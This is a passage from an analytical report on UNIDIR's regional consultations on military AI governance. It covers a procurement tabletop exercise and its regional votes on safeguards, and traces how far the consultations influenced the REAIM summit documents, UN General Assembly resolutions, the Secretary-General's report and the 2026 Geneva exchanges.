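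Nuclear risk was a particular concern in Islamabad, where states met about five weeks after the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Baloch said that South Asia had seen the first use of autonomous weapon capabilities "in a nuclear environment" and that this was leaving less time for decisions in crises. Participants feared that AI could speed up a conventional conflict until leaders have too little time to check a warning before they consider nuclear weapons. They also worried that an enemy could corrupt the data that early-warning systems use. As a starting point, they cited the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Other nuclear-armed states might join that agreement. Latin American and Caribbean states were more cautious because their region has long campaigned to ban these weapons.

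Armed groups remained a concern in every region, most of all in Africa. Participants discussed end-user agreements, licences based on a system's risk, and technical ways to trace where a system goes. But tighter controls can also hurt poorer states, which benefit from the same open-source AI that armed groups can adapt.

### The tabletop exercise

UNIDIR built the 2025 exercise around a fictional conflict that was getting worse. Participants played state officials who had two months to buy three AI systems:

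- electronic warfare equipment to disrupt an adversary's radio, infrared and radar signals;
- a swarm of stealth drones to find and track the adversary's illicit goods (sea vehicles in the Asia-Pacific meeting, aircraft elsewhere);
- a decision-support system to help commanders decide, among other things, when to use force.

UNIDIR gave participants ten possible safeguards, or "assurance measures". Three were regular legal reviews, regular performance reviews and independent third-party reviews. Two would give the buyer complete control of maintenance or of decommissioning. The others were access to all pre-deployment information (such as training data and test records), digital forensics, a duty on the supplier to keep the system reliable, disclosure of newly found vulnerabilities, and a "backdoor" through which the supplier could monitor the system. Some conflict by design. For example,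 a buyer that takes over all maintenance can't easily hold the supplier responsible for keeping the system reliable.

Each person chose three measures for each system, and the groups then discussed the results. Because attendance varied, UNIDIR divided each measure's votes by the total cast in that region for that system. For example, if ten people cast 30 votes and seven of those votes go to legal reviews, that measure scores 23.3 per cent. If votes were spread evenly, each measure would score 10 per cent, and no measure can score much above 33 per cent, even if everyone picks it.

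The table shows each region's top choice and its share of the vote.

| Region | Electronic warfare | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Pre-deployment information, 20.7% | Reliability, 22.7% | Reliability, 20.9% |
| Asia-Pacific | Performance reviews and reliability, 18.9% each | Reliability, 23.9% | Disclosure of vulnerabilities, 20.0% |
| Europe and North America | Legal reviews, 23.3% | Reliability, 18.8% | Digital forensics, 19.4% |
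| Latin America and the Caribbean | Reliability, 29.2% | Legal reviews, 25.0% | Legal reviews, 18.5% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Pre-deployment information and digital forensics, 18.2% each | Reliability, 22.7% | Legal reviews, 17.6% |

The five regions agreed most closely on legal reviews of decision-support systems, which took between 16.1 and 18.5 per cent in each. For electronic warfare, the same measure ranged from 3.0 per cent in West Asia and the Middle East to 23.3 per cent in Europe and North America. Participants explained that decision support directly influences how commanders apply the law and can affect civilians.

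Regions differed most clearly over whom to trust with the system. For decision support, complete control of maintenance received 14.7 per cent in both Africa and West Asia and the Middle East, but 3.2 per cent in Europe and North America and zero in Latin America and the Caribbean. Independent review received 16.1 per cent in Europe and North America and only 1.1 per cent in the Asia-Pacific. Participants in Islamabad linked their preference to the large role of government agencies in the region's military research. But many who wanted to take over maintenance admitted they lacked the staff and skills to do it.

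These figures come from small groups. UNIDIR published no vote totals, but the electronic warfare shares are consistent with as few as 24 votes from eight people in Latin America and the Caribbean and 30 votes from ten people in Europe and North America. With 24 votes, one vote moves a result by about four percentage points. The decision-support column for Europe and North America adds up to only 93.4 per cent, which UNIDIR does not explain. Afina writes that the method gives each participant's vote equal weight. This holds within a region, but a vote counts for more in regions where fewer people voted.

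Some of the interpretation goes beyond what the votes support. Afina describes access to pre-deployment information as one of the most consistent priorities for electronic warfare, yet it got no votes in Latin America and the Caribbean. The even spread of votes is also weak evidence for the suggestion that states see safeguards as a portfolio with no single dominant one, because everyone had to choose three measures, which forced the votes to spread, and some of the voters were outside experts, not officials.

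In the second half of the exercise, which the Geneva meeting skipped for lack of time, participants reviewed an incident in which the system first worked as intended but had unintended consequences, and later malfunctioned. Participants proposed suspending the system, sending in forensic investigators and checking the contract for the supplier's obligations. To prevent a repeat, they wanted no-go zones around protected sites and screens that show commanders the expected harm to civilians. They also wanted any software that displays a "success rate" to make clear what counts as success.

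### How reliable is the record?

One author attended all ten meetings, which makes the two rounds easier to compare, but outsiders cannot check the summaries against a transcript. Afina rarely names a state, and phrases such as "a number of participants" could mean three governments or twelve. The chapters on the roundtables and the exercise often group officials and outside experts together as "participants". Baloch's remarks allow one small check, and they match the summary on the UN, nuclear risk and human control.

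The organisers also chose whom to invite, and some states asked how they did so. Even counting Kenya, the African states that Mwende names for 2024 make up about a quarter of the countries on the continent. Afina acknowledges that the votes do not represent regional positions, and the same caution applies to claims about "states in Africa".

UNIDIR's new role most affects the finding that states turned to implementation in 2025. The institute helped set the agenda, asked about national practice and ran an exercise on putting principles into effect, so it was likely to hear a lot about implementation. The new national strategies are better evidence of a real change, because anyone can read the published ones. UNIDIR also says it had advised the summit hosts since before 2023, so it was reporting on a process it had helped shape.

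Afina argues that the divergences need not lead to fragmentation as long as states coordinate and understand each other's reasons. This is plausible for differences of emphasis, since African states can work on a regional instrument while Asian states concentrate on maritime issues. It is much less plausible for the treaty dispute, where governments may understand each other and still want opposite outcomes. Coordination has also been weaker than this would require. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, the Singapore think tank that helped organise the first consultation, reports that only 40 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit had endorsed its final document by late February 2026. Neither China nor the United States was among them. RSIS points to worsening relations between the major powers as a cause, and better understanding between regions would do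 little to change that.

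## How much of this reached the summits, the UN resolutions and the Secretary-General's report?

### The Seoul Blueprint

The consultations' most direct route into an official text was the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The Republic of Korea and the Netherlands had convened the five regional meetings that year, and Korea then hosted the summit, which produced the Blueprint for Action. Afina writes that Korea "crystallized" the regional perspectives in this document.

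The Blueprint, which REAIM (2024) issued, has 20 points. The table compares some of them with what states had said earlier that year.

| Subject | 2024 consultations | Blueprint for Action |
|---|---|---|
| Law | All regions wanted compliance with international law; African states stressed regional instruments | International law applies, including, "as applicable", the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, and "as appropriate" regional instruments |
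| Human involvement | Needed for accountability, though some states thought a person in the loop was not always feasible | "Appropriate human involvement", including measures on judgement and control over the use of force |
| Capacity-building | Valued in every region | A commitment to cooperate on it, so that developing countries can take full part in the discussions |
| Other stakeholders | Welcome, but states disagreed on whether they should help to make norms | Invited to engage "as appropriate", for example through regular exchanges and case studies |
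| Binding rules | Sharp disagreement | "International normative frameworks", with no indication of whether these would bind anyone |

The summit and UN texts match the consultations well where the regions already agreed. Where the regions had disagreed, the drafters mostly used the word "appropriate", which each government can interpret for itself. A state that wanted a treaty and a state that opposed one could both sign without changing their positions. This is normal in diplomacy, but "crystallized" somewhat overstates the result.

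In 2025, Latin American and Caribbean states said they would have preferred the Blueprint to put more emphasis on preventing risks, and some feared that its reference to nuclear weapons could legitimise such weapons. Participants elsewhere wanted more on the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, or a clearer account of which forms of human involvement are acceptable. A few states had commented on the draft in online consultations before the summit, while a few others said they first saw the text when they arrived.

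The Blueprint's drafters also had sources other than the consultations. The nuclear clause calls for human control over all "actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The Secretary-General's 2025 report uses the same phrase to describe a commitment by certain nuclear-weapon states, so the phrase more likely came from those states than from the regional meetings. The clause on humans remaining "responsible and accountable" repeats the Call to Action from The Hague, which predates the consultations by a year. The Blueprint also includes the idea that accountability cannot pass to machines, which the expert group on LAWS had already agreed on in 2019.

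Much of this vocabulary is in common use. Sweijs and Romansky's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* identifies seven themes that recur across international initiatives: accordance with international law, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, mitigation of bias and harm, reliability, governability, and exchange of practices. The Blueprint's short list of principles covers at least five of them. Similar sentences in the Blueprint and a UNIDIR report are therefore weak evidence that one led to the other.

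The changes between The Hague's Call to Action and Seoul's Blueprint are better evidence. The Blueprint mentions international humanitarian law and the UN, which the Call to Action did not. Its reference to regional instruments fits the African position closely. Its signatories recognise that states are at different stages of adopting AI and have different security concerns. They also acknowledge REAIM's "relevant regional events", though only in a long list of other initiatives.

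The consultations probably influenced the Blueprint, but there is no sign that UNIDIR contributed separately, and the document does not mention UNIDIR. As a convener, Korea could hear the states' views directly. UNIDIR's summary of the meetings and its RAISE brief came out only in the month of the summit, which is very late to change a text that governments had to clear.

### Resolution 79/239

The Netherlands and Korea then took the subject to the General Assembly. They sponsored resolution 79/239, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* records that it was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI.

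In the resolution, the Assembly affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, encourages states to address the opportunities and challenges, and resolves to bridge divides between countries. The resolution lists eleven stages of the life cycle: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. RAISE had made life cycle management a priority and drawn particular attention to decommissioning. But the Blueprint also covers the "entire life cycle", and nothing in the UN documents attributes the list to UNIDIR.

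The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to summarise them in a report. This kept the new discussion separate from the expert group on those weapons. The Assembly also asked for the views of international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, but did not start negotiations.

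Persi Paoli and colleagues credit the REAIM summits and a separate Political Declaration on military AI with building momentum for the resolution. This is credible because the Netherlands and Korea, which began the summits, also sponsored the resolution. Their role in both is the strongest link between the consultations and the UN.

### UNIDIR's advice to states and its own submission

On 12 February 2025, UNODA asked states for their views, and it reproduced the replies it had received by 11 April. UNIDIR helped governments write their replies with a briefing note, *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), which provided background, points to consider and a reading list drawn from UNIDIR's research and selected outside publications. The note was also meant to help make the Secretary-General's report geographically representative.

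Only 31 of the UN's 193 member states replied in time, and 15 of those were European. Egypt was the only African state to do so, and no Caribbean state did. Kenya, which hosted a regional consultation in both years, did not reply in time, and neither did the United States. The note may have influenced some of the replies, but a government that borrowed from it had no reason to cite it.

UNIDIR also made a submission of its own. It takes up about four pages of the report's annexes, under "scientific community", and the longer version is a ten-step road map that UNIDIR published in July 2025. Persi Paoli and colleagues divide the steps among three levels:

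- At the UN, states would set up a platform for regular dialogue on military AI. They would adapt existing AI principles to military use, develop confidence-building measures there and run training programmes for countries that need them.
- Regional organisations would tailor confidence-building measures and guidelines to local conditions, and regions would compare notes with each other.
- Each state would write a national strategy and set up oversight bodies such as an ethics board. It would also repeat its legal reviews, improve its data practices, train its personnel and update its military guidelines.

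The regional consultations shaped UNIDIR's advice in the road map, where Persi Paoli and colleagues repeatedly cite Afina's report on the 2024 round when they discuss what counts as the military domain. It is harder to establish whether that advice then shaped what the UN did.

### The Secretary-General's report

The Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78), appeared in June 2025. Most of its 151 pages are annexes. The main text summarises states' submissions and ends with the Secretary-General's own conclusions. All other submissions, including those from UNIDIR and Microsoft, the only company to send its views, appear only in the annexes. UNIDIR's arguments could therefore appear in the main text only if a state repeated them or the Secretary-General adopted them.

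The main text mentions UNIDIR once, in paragraph 40, which records that states mentioned taking part in activities organised by UNODA and UNIDIR. Paragraph 43 lists the 2024 consultations among useful regional initiatives, and gives the Netherlands as the location of the European and North American meeting, although it took place online. Both paragraphs show that states thought the work worth mentioning, but neither links any particular idea to it.

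In paragraph 49, states' priorities for future dialogue include common terminology, confidence-building measures and data governance, which resemble RAISE's priorities. Some overlap was almost inevitable because the list is so broad, also covering compliance with international law, human rights, AI that directly supports combat, technology transfer and national regulation of companies.

The Secretary-General's conclusions are closer to UNIDIR's. He recommends steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, much like the UN platform in UNIDIR's road map, and encourages regional confidence-building measures suited to local conditions, as UNIDIR does. UNIDIR made its submission before he reported, so it may have had some influence. But the states' replies are enough to explain the recommendation, since several proposed a dedicated process, such as an open-ended working group,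 which any UN member can join.

Some of the replies criticised the kind of work UNIDIR had been supporting. States warned that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the debate, and that their outcomes left out the views of some states concerned and could undermine more inclusive work. Several opposed the idea of "norms, rules and principles" for responsible development and use because it lacked consensus. Others argued that a new UN process would be inappropriate for now. Many states wanted companies, researchers and civil society in future discussions, but the summary also records the view that decisions should remain "the sole prerogative of States", which would allow a body like RAISE to advise but not to vote.

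The complaint about missing views is partly fair, because summit hosts choose whom to invite. But the UN invited every member state to reply, and fewer replied in time than had signed the Call to Action in The Hague. An open invitation is of little use to a foreign ministry that has nobody to write a reply, which is one reason the Secretary-General asked for help building states' capacity so that all of them could take part.

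The 2025 consultations came too late to influence any of this. The first began more than five weeks after the deadline for replies, so anything the replies have in common with that second round came from elsewhere.

### A second resolution and a smaller step

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Since 2024, votes in favour had risen by eight and votes against had risen from two to five, with the United States moving from support to opposition. Its delegation feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose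 UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, which UNODA would then summarise for the Assembly's autumn session. The Netherlands and Korea had again led the effort. The Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* statement to the First Committee says the two countries wanted the meeting open to all stakeholders, in keeping with the range of contributions to the Secretary-General's report.

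The Assembly agreed to a single meeting with no power to decide anything, which was much less than the Secretary-General or UNIDIR had recommended. Persi Paoli and colleagues had wanted a platform for regular dialogue. The meeting did bring the subject into a UN forum where non-governmental participants could speak, as both the Secretary-General and UNIDIR had wanted.

### What states thought of REAIM

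In the 2025 consultations, UNIDIR asked states what the summits had achieved. Many valued REAIM as an informal place to discuss military AI and to hear from industry about the technology. Some said the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their national policies, and participants also said REAIM had informed legal reviews of new weapons.

The boldest claim concerns Africa, where many strategies emerged, or began to take shape, in 2024 and 2025. Participants took this as a sign that the 2024 consultations had worked. The timing fits, but the General Assembly took up military AI in the same period, and governments everywhere were writing AI strategies. The participants who credited the consultations were also attending the next round at the organisers' invitation. A ministry's account of why it started its strategy would be stronger evidence, but Afina does not name a country that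 gave one.

The criticism is more specific and so easier to believe. The dispute over talks outside the UN came up again, and states with few diplomats wanted to keep those they had for the First Committee. Some saw REAIM as led by the West and suspected double standards. Others couldn't tell who was responsible for it between summits. Visas and the reliance on English also caused practical problems, and separate invitations to different ministries had caused friction within some governments.

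States that already had a position on military AI found it easier to endorse the summit documents, and states without one gave that as a reason for not endorsing them. Many states that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept attending the consultations. UNIDIR's help with national strategies could therefore matter more for future endorsements than another round of meetings, although a state that works out its position may find that it disagrees with the text.

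### A Coruña, February 2026

The third summit produced *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), a 28-point document that is more practical than its predecessors. It covers testing systems before use, audit trails, incident reporting, training for operators and the design of their screens. *Pathways to Action* recommends that states consider crisis-communication arrangements and suggests that they might appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". It also recommends that decision-support systems support human judgement and not replace it.

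Several of these points had come up in the 2025 consultations, in some cases during UNIDIR's own exercise. Digital forensics was among the safeguards in that exercise, and the summit document recommends it as a way to establish accountability. Participants had also discussed interfaces that show commanders the likely harm to civilians. Spain hosted the summit and had co-convened the consultations, so it could easily have brought these ideas into the text. This is the strongest evidence that UNIDIR influenced any of the official documents, but it is circumstantial, because the summit document credits neither UNIDIR nor the consultations.

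The summit text does credit the Global Commission that the Dutch government had set up. The signatories take note of the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, and adopt a "responsible by design" approach, which shows that the commission's idea reached the text. UNIDIR contributed indirectly through its two researchers on the commission's advisory group.

The document omits other requests from the consultations. It has no guideline on what buyers should demand from suppliers, only a recommendation to include testing requirements in procurement. It does not address liability after a sale or a long-term strategy for REAIM. The consultations also recommended acknowledging UNIDIR's draft guidelines for national strategies, but the signatories did not.

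The text also no longer mentions nuclear weapons. The omission suits the Latin American and Caribbean states that had objected to the Seoul wording, though participants from other regions had wanted more on the subject. Even so, Chile, Ecuador and Panama are the only Latin American or Caribbean states among the 45 endorsers listed in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Four endorsers are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and 28 are European.

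All the governments that hosted or co-hosted a regional consultation in either year are on the list, except Costa Rica. Hosting may have made them more committed to REAIM, or they may have offered to host because they already supported it.

### Geneva, June 2026

The informal exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists UNIDIR's Afina as one of three speakers on current developments. Persi Paoli is the only speaker listed for the session on existing and proposed norms, so UNIDIR was to introduce the subject that divides states most. Michael Karimian of Microsoft, UNIDIR's partner in RAISE, is listed as a speaker on design and testing.

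The programme also covered topics that UNIDIR had worked on for years. One session dealt with terms that technical, legal and military people understand differently, starting with "military domain". The organisers based three other sessions on the life cycle stages in the two resolutions.

Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend the discussions and that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Many participants insisted that humans must make decisions on using nuclear weapons. The discussion was less hypothetical than in earlier years because US forces had used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran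 between February and April.

India's ambassador told the meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. This statement can't be counted as an effect of the Seoul Blueprint or of the Singapore consultation, which India attended in 2024. The phrase is almost identical to one in the Blueprint, but the expert group on LAWS had already agreed similar wording in 2019.

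Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the exchanges as a possible step towards a single permanent forum, but says the number of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance are likely to make this difficult. Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months preparing options for the General Assembly's autumn session.
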